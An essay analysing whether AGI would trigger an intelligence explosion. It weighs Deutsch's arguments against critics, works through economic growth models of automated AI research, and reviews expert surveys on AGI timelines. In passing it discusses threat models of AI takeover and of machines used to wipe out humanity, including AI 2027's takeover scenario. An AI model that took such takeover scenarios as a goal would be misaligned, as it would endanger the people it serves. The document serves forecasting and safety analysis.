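Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of an AGI for a year, and each thinks ten times as fast as a person. Together they do 100,000 × 10 = 1,000,000 person-years of thinking. The company first asks them to examine ten million unrelated mathematical conjectures, each of which would take one person a tenth of a year. That is a million person-years of work, so the copies finish it in one year, while a thousand human mathematicians would take a thousand years.

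Now suppose the company gives them a single problem with ten steps. Each step would take a person a year, and nobody can start a step without the result of the one before. One copy, working ten times as fast as a person, can finish all ten in a year. The other 99,999 copies can't speed this up. If each step also ends with a three-year wait for a satellite, a person needs 4 years per step and finishes in 40, while the AGI needs 3.1 years per step and finishes in 31.

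The same machines are therefore a million times faster than one person at the first task, ten times faster at the second and about 1.3 times faster at the third. Most research mixes all three kinds of task, in proportions that aren't obvious. If a step takes a year because a researcher spends most of it on wrong guesses, many copies could finish sooner by trying different guesses at once. Deutsch's account of discovery as guessing and correcting makes this seem quite likely. The copies would have to guess differently, which is easy enough to arrange in a program that uses random numbers.

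Toby Ord raises a difficulty closer to Deutsch's satellite example. In Wiblin's summary of their conversation, Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to an exceptionally bright university graduate who hasn't yet learned a senior job. He thinks learning the job could take from six months to twenty years, depending on the job. Copies of the system could shorten that time by pooling their experience, and simulations might help too, but no copy can have experience of events that haven't happened yet.

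These delays would probably slow AGI's effects on medicine and industry more than its effects on AI research, where experiments run on computers. But AI researchers still compete for chips and wait for training runs to finish. How far such bottlenecks would hold back growth depends on quantities that Deutsch doesn't try to estimate.

### Why prehistoric people invented so little

Deutsch told Sana's hosts that *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals must have been able to create explanations, because they made technology that genes alone couldn't have produced. On his account, creative minds have therefore existed for at least hundreds of thousands of years, perhaps one or two million. For nearly all of that time, people could have wondered how to make a campfire last longer, but they very rarely did.

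His explanation builds on his view that creativity evolved for absorbing customs. Cultures survived when people copied them faithfully, and in the 2019 essay he says children must have begun life full of ideas and then been trained so oppressively that as adults they dreaded any new behaviour. If this is right, rapid progress requires a society that tolerates new ideas as well as creative minds.

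The argument's weak point is its evidence for the oppression, which Deutsch infers mainly from the lack of progress he wants to explain. Small populations, the absence of writing and the daily work of finding food might explain much of that lack instead. In a footnote, Deutsch credits the writer Matt Ridley with stressing population's effect on progress, but says population has never been the biggest factor, citing ancient Athens compared with the rest of the world at the time. That example shows that culture matters a great deal among societies that already had farming and writing, but it is weaker evidence about scattered bands that had neither.

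Even if Deutsch is right about prehistory, an AGI, unlike early people, would start with access to the whole of science and developers who want it to invent things. Deutsch writes in the same essay that if early people had used their creativity for innovation, each innovation would have created opportunities for more, "and so on exponentially". He adds that this is what we hope will happen when we create artificial thinkers. So his account of history suggests that creativity tends to produce accelerating progress unless something suppresses it, which is close to what people who expect an explosion believe.

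Deutsch could answer that a company which forced its AGIs to obey would repeat the prehistoric mistake, harming their creativity and stalling progress. Free AGIs would choose their own work and pay for their own computers, so they wouldn't multiply explosively either. This is his most coherent case against an explosion, but it depends on his doubtful claim that obedience and creativity are incompatible.

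### Häggström's rebuttal

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch disputed Vernor Vinge's prediction that superhuman minds would end the human era. He argued that there could be no superhuman minds, because human minds are already universal. He concluded that "in every important sense, humans and AIs will never be other than equal".

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of new technology, answered Deutsch in *Here Be Dragons* (2016). Häggström was willing to suppose that Deutsch's theory of universality was correct. But he wrote that people still have plenty of cognitive and other shortcomings, so the theory doesn't rule out robots capable of exterminating humanity. The military superiority of such robots would surely be an important inequality between humans and AIs. In the comments under his blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (2022), Häggström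 argued that if being a universal explainer protected people from an army of robots, it would also make it impossible for him to lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen.

An anonymous defender of Deutsch replied that Deutsch had never argued that robots couldn't wipe out humanity. The defender also complained that Häggström had left out important parts of the passage. In the missing sentences, which the defender supplied, Deutsch says that automation can carry out "the existing kind of human thinking" faster and with more working memory. So Deutsch allowed for superhuman speed but denied that there could be a superhuman kind of mind.

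The defender is right about what Deutsch meant. In the 2019 essay, Deutsch says that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are", and expects some of them to be criminals and enemies of civilisation. But Häggström's objection still holds, because speed can decide a war. An enemy with human abilities and failings would be much more dangerous if it could think ten times as fast and field 100,000 copies of itself.

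The defender also quoted Elliot Temple, who commented on drafts of Deutsch's book. Temple says that an AGI with a thousand times the computing power of a human brain would be very roughly as good as a thousand people. He means this to lower expectations, since a thousand people are not all-powerful. But anyone who could buy a computer that did the thinking of a thousand researchers could expand a laboratory as fast as hardware became available. Temple's estimate is also hard to reconcile with Deutsch's view that a second copy of a person adds almost nothing.

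### Harm from machines that aren't people

Deutsch's reassurances are mostly about persons. He says an AGI raised in an open society would have no inherent tendency to violence and would have its own interests to pursue. Neither point applies to a very capable machine that isn't a person. A chess engine beats every human at chess, though it has no creativity by Deutsch's standards. A similar machine that was as good at breaking into computer networks or designing pathogens could harm people without having an inner life, just as viruses have killed millions without understanding anything.

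Deutsch replies that forcing a person to direct all their creativity at a single obsession makes them worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. He dismisses Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the planet into paper clips because such a mind would fail at the first problem it hadn't expected. An uncreative machine should do worse still, and people could outwit it. That might be true of a long struggle, but a pathogen could do its damage before anyone had worked out a response. People could also supply the creativity the machine lacked. Deutsch says that the existential dangers from growing knowledge come from weapons in the hands of civilisation's enemies, and uncreative AI could be one of those weapons.

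AI without creativity could also speed up the development of AI. Deutsch wrote in 2011 that people could delegate the "perspiration" phases of thinking to automata. He told Sana's hosts that ordinary AI can itself improve, and so speed up progress even more. This feedback loop doesn't require an AGI. How far it could go depends on how much of AI research is perspiration, such as writing code and running tests, and how often the work stops until somebody has a new idea.

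### Hall's critique of AI 2027

In a long series of YouTube videos, Hall has applied Deutsch's ideas to *AI 2027*, which describes how the world might reach AGI by 2027 and an AI takeover by 2030. Hall and others agree with Deutsch that more computing power won't turn a language model into a creative mind. They expect AI to automate narrow tasks while people continue to supply new explanations.

They also object to this kind of forecasting on principle, with an argument from Popper. The growth of knowledge depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, and anyone who could predict such an idea in detail would already have it. They conclude that *AI 2027* is prophecy, however many trends and statistics it contains. They don't accept that it might be wrong only about the dates, since that assumes the events are coming.

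Popper's argument is sound, but it applies only to what people will discover, not how quickly. For decades, chip makers roughly predicted how many transistors they would fit on a chip, though they couldn't have described the inventions that would make it possible. Such trends can break without warning, so the critics have reason to distrust any particular date. But if nobody can forecast the growth of knowledge at all, Deutsch can't forecast that AGI won't cause an explosion. He told Sana's hosts that he couldn't predict humanity's future even one year ahead.

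Some of these critics add that a mind more intelligent than ours should also be more moral, because intellectual and moral progress both come from better explanations. They think a superintelligence that understood physics would also understand why murder is wrong. Deutsch is less optimistic and expects some AGIs to be criminals. Human murderers usually know that murder is wrong, and a machine could also understand why it is wrong and still commit it.

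## Mathematical models of an intelligence explosion

Deutsch argues that copies of a mind add little and that experiments take time however fast anyone thinks. Economists have modeled both effects with equations that show how strong they would have to be to prevent an intelligence explosion. These equations make more precise the argument for an explosion, which Good made in prose in 1965 and the philosopher David Chalmers set out as numbered premises in 2010.

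### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

Good's argument starts from an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including designing better machines. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes Good's conclusion that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Machines could keep designing better successors without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, which designs one 5 per cent more capable, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent more capable than the first.

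Chalmers's paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* makes the missing step explicit. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines will reach human-level intelligence before long.
2. If they do, machines more intelligent than any person will follow soon after.
3. If those exist, superintelligent machines will follow soon after.
4. So superintelligent machines will exist before too long.

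By "superintelligent" he means as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He qualifies every line with the condition that nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision not to build the machines. His timescales are loose. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so someone could accept the whole argument and expect nothing dramatic in this century.

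The second premise depends on how people get to human-level AI. Parents produce human-level intelligence by having children, but they can't extend that method to produce greater intelligence. Chalmers thinks engineers will probably use a method they can extend. His third premise relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis fails for the machines in the example above, because each is more capable than the last but achieves a smaller improvement. Chalmers recognised that such diminishing returns could defeat his argument, but he had no data on how quickly returns diminish in AI research.

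### The growth model

Most recent models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × R^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. Modellers usually measure A as efficiency, so doubling A halves the computing power developers need for the same result. R is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

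The exponent λ measures the returns to effort at any one time. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. Deutsch's claim that a second copy of him would add almost nothing amounts to saying that λ is close to zero for identical copies. The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as A grows. If β is 0.5 and A has quadrupled, the same effort produces half the percentage growth it used to.

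Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets these chips run twice as many artificial researchers, so R rises in step with A. Replacing R with A gives:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, θ × A^(λ−β). This rises with A only if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers speed up progress more than the harder problems slow it. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before.

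The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 1.3 months | 31 months |
| 0 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| −0.25 | 1.19 | 29 months | 148 months |

In the top row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 38 months (6 ÷ (1 − 0.84)). In the bottom row, progress keeps slowing but never stops, and a thousandfold improvement in twelve years would still make AI a remarkable technology.

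The rows differ little at first. After two doublings, 11 months have passed in the top row and 13 in the bottom one, so a company that had just automated its research could see rapid progress for a year without knowing which path it was on.

### Why the infinite result can't be right

Software can't really become infinitely efficient in 38 months, and Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models believes it would. Physicists who find an infinity in a model usually take it as a sign that something they left out becomes important before that point, and he suggests reading these models the same way. Software presumably has some maximum efficiency, and growth must level off as it gets close. The model could still be accurate for much of the growth before then. If the maximum were a million times today's efficiency, the first thousandfold improvement might follow the top row closely.

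Ord also shows that the infinite result depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real AI systems improve in steps, because somebody has to design, train and deploy a new version before it can help build the next one. He calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If this time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of steps fit into any period, and A stays finite however large each step is.

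In the top row of the table, the fifth doubling starts about 19 months in and takes only three months. If each new generation takes at least that long, staying on the curve afterwards would require each generation to be more than twice as efficient as the one before, by a growing margin. Growth could still be faster than exponential, which Ord considers the normal outcome when each generation brings a larger proportional improvement than the last. Such growth would be finite, but it could still be hard for a society to keep up with.

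The model is also too conservative, because it increases the number of artificial researchers but not their intelligence. Ord calls this a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent whenever that was the better use of its time.

### When research needs more than researchers

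The calculation so far has treated thinking as the only input to research. But AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas by training models, and better software doesn't create more chips. To account for this limit, R can depend on both research labour, L, and the computing power available for experiments, E. One simple formula is R = 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/E).

If E stays at 1, R is 1 when L is 1. Ten times the labour raises R to 1.82, and a thousand times the labour raises it to just under its cap of 2. Once R is close to this cap, the growth rate of A is about θ × A^(−β) × 2^λ, which falls as A rises, whatever the value of λ. If β is 0.5, each doubling then takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. With a limited supply of chips, what would have been an explosion would instead be an initial burst of progress followed by slowing growth.

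The cap exists because labour and computing power are poor substitutes in that formula. If researchers could get the same information from fewer or smaller experiments, extra labour could raise R without limit. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. A fixed supply of computing power caps R when this elasticity is below one, but not when it is above one.

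Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in their 2025 paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to see how the companies' mix of staff and computing power changed with the relative price of the two. Their first specification gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which implies no cap. Their second assumed that experiments must grow with the largest models to remain informative, and gave an elasticity of about zero, which implies a tight cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls these findings inconclusive.

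The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work in large models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) says that small experiments may reveal little about frontier models, but that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models and might learn to do it better. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to develop modern neural networks, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

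A shortage of chips could hold back progress in another way if new algorithms only work well in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals the smaller of T × A and T × T, where T is the computing power used for training. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 increases capability from 10 to 100, but raising A further to a million leaves it at 100. They cite research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that past algorithms did help large models more than small ones. But developers were building larger models every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that suited large models. If they had been short of chips, they might have found different ones.

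AI may also be good at only some parts of the work. If training used two processes that each took half the computing power, and AI could improve only one, training would still need at least half as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven abilities to produce growth spurts, which stall unless AI also starts to improve the other process.

### Estimates of λ and β

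Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but the ratio λ/β, which most researchers call r, is easier to estimate. AI software has improved at a fairly steady rate while research effort has grown. For the rate to stay steady, the benefit of the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. So λ × (growth rate of R) = β × (growth rate of A), and r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. If effort doubled every year and software efficiency doubled every eight months, r would be 1.5. The value of λ exceeds β exactly when r exceeds 1.

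In a March 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed historical evidence of this kind and concluded that if AI automated AI research, progress could plausibly overcome diminishing returns and accelerate. Chan and colleagues use later estimates by Anson Ho and Whitfill, who put the central values of r for three areas of AI research between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise to ten times today's within about a year and a half.

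The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. For example, r is 1.2 when λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, and each doubling then takes 97 per cent as long as the last. It is also 1.2 when λ is 0.96 and β is 0.8, but each doubling then takes about 90 per cent as long.

For *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden ran a model many times with different values for the initial speed-up from automation, for r, and for how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They estimated a probability of about 60 per cent that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. But their values for r ran from about 0.4 to 3.6. Progress fades quickly at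 the low end of that range and accelerates rapidly at the high end, so the probabilities mostly reflect how likely they assumed each value to be.

Both growth rates in the ratio are uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of how quickly AI software improves, ranging from 1.5-fold a year for the main stage of training in small models to tenfold a year for the whole process. If research effort triples each year, r is about 0.4 on the lowest estimate and 2.1 on the highest. Their own calculation uses threefold software improvement a year, which makes r equal to 1, the threshold for acceleration.

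Past values of r also might not hold after automation, because companies made their historical progress while their chip supplies were growing quickly. In the model's scenario, AI would have to keep finding improvements at a similar rate with the chips it already had.

### Sceptical arguments about diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that believers in an intelligence explosion are predicting extraordinary growth, sustained over a long period, and have not provided the extraordinary evidence this requires. He points out that ideas usually get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, and that physical resources are limited. One of his examples is computer chips, where the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of transistors took 18 times as many researchers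 in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

This example supports Thorstad less than it seems to. Transistor density doubled about 21 times over that period while research effort doubled about four times, so r was roughly 5. Ideas did get harder to find, but so slowly that progress would still have accelerated if each improvement in chips had brought a matching increase in researchers. That didn't happen because the researchers were people, which automation would change.

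Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer. Nobody has observed the loop running without people, and a model that fits the past can't show that no new bottleneck will appear. But he is arguing against an explosion that carries AI far beyond human intelligence. The claim that AI could make three years of progress in one year is much weaker and needs much less evidence, and progress that fast could still overwhelm the people trying to manage it.

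François Chollet, an AI researcher who was then at Google, made a different objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence doesn't reside in the brain alone, because what a person can achieve also depends on their body, their surroundings and, above all, the tools and knowledge of their civilisation. A smarter brain in a box would therefore soon be limited by its circumstances. He wrote that no individual human can design an intelligence greater than their own, though civilisation as a whole might over a long time. He added that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet exponentially growing resources have produced only steady progress.

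Chollet is right that a lone genius would not get far. But an AI at a large company could draw on most of civilisation's written knowledge, and it would not work alone. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems. Such a group would be more like a civilisation than a lone genius, though its members might share the same blind spots.

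His comparison with science has a weakness as well, because it depends on the units. Progress may look linear when measured by the number of major discoveries but exponential when measured by the cost of reading a genome. Even the lowest estimate above for AI software efficiency, a 1.5-fold gain every year, is exponential. Science also never had a direct way to turn its discoveries into more scientists.

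### Slow adoption outside the laboratory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will transform the world quickly even if its abilities grow quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. They argue that adoption takes decades because firms have to reorganise their work, and hospitals, courts and other institutions have good reasons to be cautious. They also think developers need feedback from real use to improve their products, so slow adoption would slow development too.

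The figures for ordinary firms support them so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three.

However, an intelligence explosion could begin without these firms. The loop in the model runs inside an AI company, which can use its own software without permission from customers or regulators and can check many of the results automatically. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate alone in the near term than together with broad ones, and expect this to bring rapid advances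 in mathematics and software but slow progress in messier fields.

Adoption would matter more if computing power were a bottleneck, because companies would then have to keep buying chips, and customers or investors would have to pay for them. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a separate loop, in which better AI raises revenue, revenue pays for more chips, and more chips produce better AI. Slow adoption would weaken this loop directly. How strongly Narayanan and Kapoor's argument counts against an explosion therefore depends on the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu could not determine.

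In a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes observers who regard the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Programmers have used software to write better software for decades without an intelligence explosion, so researchers need to measure how strong the present feedback loop is.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

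AI still does only part of the research at AI companies, so R rises more slowly than A. If a 1 per cent improvement in software raises research effort by m per cent, the condition for acceleration becomes r × m > 1. If AI did all the research, R would rise in step with A and m would be 1.

To estimate m, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They infer from the past relationship between computing power and scores that tripling software efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points. They set r at 1. With these figures, progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make the company's research at least 15 per cent more productive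 to meet that condition.

They put the actual figure at about 9 per cent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Staff Anthropic surveyed in 2026 thought AI had made them about four times as productive, which is roughly what a gain of 9 per cent per point compounds to over 16 points. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. The authors think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and they conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself.

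This conclusion is fragile. An average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and the authors believe the gain per point has been growing. Their choice of r matters just as much. If software efficiency improved tenfold a year, the highest estimate in their list, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they estimate. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

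Chan and colleagues also judge that AI's contribution hasn't reached the threshold, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the agreement between the two papers adds little evidence. They add that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, and describe the route to an explosion as coherent and consistent with the existing evidence. Eth and Davidson are among Chan's co-authors, and the paper's values of r come partly from Whitfill. Most of the quantitative case rests on the work of a few researchers who often write together. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test takeoff models as adversarially as others already test climate models.

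Such a test would need figures that only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI to do research, as opposed to paying staff or running experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The effect of that growth on R depends on the starting share. A rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent would hardly affect R, but a rise from 0.5 to 50 per cent would change it greatly.

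## Expert surveys and the record of past predictions

The growth models predict an explosion or a slowdown depending on numbers that economists can only roughly estimate. A more direct way to forecast AGI is to ask the people who work on AI. In surveys since 2016, the typical date they give for AGI has moved much closer, but it also varies by decades depending on how the question is worded. Past predictions have both badly overestimated and badly underestimated progress in AI.

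### The main surveys

Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*: people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at two linked conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Each respondent gave the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The median year for a 50 per cent chance was 2040 overall and 2050 among the most cited authors.

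They also asked about takeoff, or how likely it is that once such machines exist, machines will soon greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within thirty. People from the AGI conferences put the thirty-year chance at 90 per cent, while the most cited authors put it at 50.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run a larger survey four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which went to people who had recently published at six leading venues for AI research. That round used a stricter criterion than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, and the average of these curves reached 50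 per cent in 2047.

The next round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the forecast date for all tasks had moved to 2042. The 2016 forecast was 2061, so over eight years the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, around the launch of ChatGPT.

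The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked about methods instead of dates in the survey for its 2025 panel report on the future of AI research. Seventy-six per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the most recent large survey. The institute questions a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, and separately a group of superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting contests. The survey uses the 90th-percentile test of AGI and also requires that the AI cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces.

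| Survey | When people answered | Who answered | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | November 2012 to May 2013 | 170 of 549 invited (31 per cent) | Machines do most professions as well as a typical person | 50 per cent by 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | 2,778 researchers (15 per cent of those invited) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50 per cent by 2047 |
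| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | As above | Machines could do every occupation | 50 per cent by 2116 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 researchers, after a 10 per cent response | Every task | 50 per cent by 2042 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | As above | Every occupation | 50 per cent by 2098 |
| AAAI | Report of 2025 | 475 people | Scaling present methods yields AGI | 76 per cent say unlikely or very unlikely |
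| Forecasting Research Institute | April to May 2026 | Expert panel | AGI, on the 90th-percentile test | 80 per cent before 2100; median 2050 if so |

Some people who doubt present methods still expect AGI soon, as Goertzel does, so the AAAI result doesn't necessarily imply long timelines. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. Of these, 52 per cent thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and 66 per cent thought it already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18 per cent must have held both views. We can't infer much about the whole field from such a small poll.

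### What researchers say about an intelligence explosion

Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. In their version of the argument, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years once AI systems did nearly all research and development. The median respondent chose the middle of five answers, a 41 to 60 per cent chance.

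Respondents also estimated what would happen after machines could do every task. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive technological progress within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. For AI vastly better than humans at all professions, the median estimates over the same periods were 10 per cent and 60 per cent. The typical researcher therefore thought a fast takeoff unlikely, but likely enough to take seriously.

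These answers had barely changed since 2016, while the predicted date for all tasks had moved 14 years closer. Researchers apparently came to expect human-level AI sooner without expecting it to improve faster afterwards. Only about 300 people answered each of these questions in 2023, most of them before AI companies reported that AI was doing a substantial share of the companies' own research.

A smaller study found academics more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at AI companies. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. AI Impacts finds its survey respondents through their publications, and Portfolio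 reports that company researchers are probably under-represented because their employers now publish less. A survey that reached more of them might find more belief in an intelligence explosion, but it would also give more weight to people whose employers benefit from that belief.

### Tasks and occupations

Respondents in 2023 expected machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years after they could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2024 the gap was still 56 years. Yet an occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation at once or soon afterwards.

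Sarma and colleagues say the date is later because it includes economic deployment, but respondents were told to consider only whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Grace and colleagues think some people may have ignored this instruction, and they suggest other possible causes. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties they hadn't considered when asked about "tasks". Also, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science.

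Nobody knows which date better expresses what researchers believe. Reporting only 2047 makes them look much more confident of AGI in the next few decades than their answers on occupations suggest. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two questions and gives a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. That range is closer to what the respondents said than a single year is.

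### Years and probabilities

AI Impacts also asked about dates in two ways. It gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for the years, such as how long it would be until there was a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task. It gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probabilities, such as the chance that this would happen within 20 years. If people had a settled forecast in mind, the two methods would give about the same curve.

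In the 2023 survey, respondents who supplied years gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do all tasks by 2040, while those who supplied probabilities put that point at 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from giving the two groups equal weight. The 17-year gap between the groups is wider than the 13-year shift in the forecast that attracted attention that year.

Even so, the shift was probably real. Even the longer of these two waits was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so a change in the mix of questions couldn't have produced it. Surveys like these are better evidence of which way opinion is moving than of when AGI will arrive.

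Grace and colleagues cite an extreme example from research by Ezra Karger and others. College graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. Graduates gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of some other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to probabilities than most graduates, but few have any practice estimating the date of an unprecedented event.

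### Who chooses to answer

Most of the researchers AI Impacts invited never replied, which could bias the survey's average probabilities. Suppose those who replied in 2023 gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 on average, but the other 85 per cent of invited researchers would have given 30 per cent. The average for everyone invited would then be 33 per cent (0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 30).

A commenter on a forum post by AI Impacts argues that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the survey because they misunderstand its method. Her team found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. That is some reassurance, but people of the same age, country and research field can still differ in how much they care about the future of AI.

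Müller and Bostrom's sample shows the problem more clearly. Of the people from the AGI conferences, 65 per cent replied, against 10 per cent of the Greek association, so AGI enthusiasts made up 42 per cent of all responses. A survey at a Harvard event is also a warning, though it concerned danger rather than dates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median audience member began the event putting the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at around 50 per cent. The median AI Impacts respondent to a very similar question put it at 5 per cent. The organisers attribute the difference partly to who chose to come, and partly to changes in the wording and the two years between the surveys.

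### Dates that assume AGI will arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance. Someone who held both views would give AGI only a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). That chance would reach 50 per cent in about 2057, because the experts' median forecast puts three-quarters of the conditional probability before 2065. The calculation is rough, since the two medians may come from different people, but 2057 is the fairer date to compare with the AI Impacts dates. Müller and Bostrom's averages also exclude anyone who answered "never", as 16.5 per cent did when asked for the year by which they would be 90 per cent sure.

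There is no agreed test for AGI, so the institute asks panellists to forecast whether more than half of the panel will one day say that it exists. A panellist who expects colleagues to be slow to admit it should give a later date than for AGI itself. Answers of this kind are easy to misreport. The institute described one result as the probability of a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, until a critic pointed out the mistake. According to a correction to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23 per cent of panellists to say that this scenario matched events best. Someone could be certain that the scenario won't happen and still expect a quarter of the panel to say that it has.

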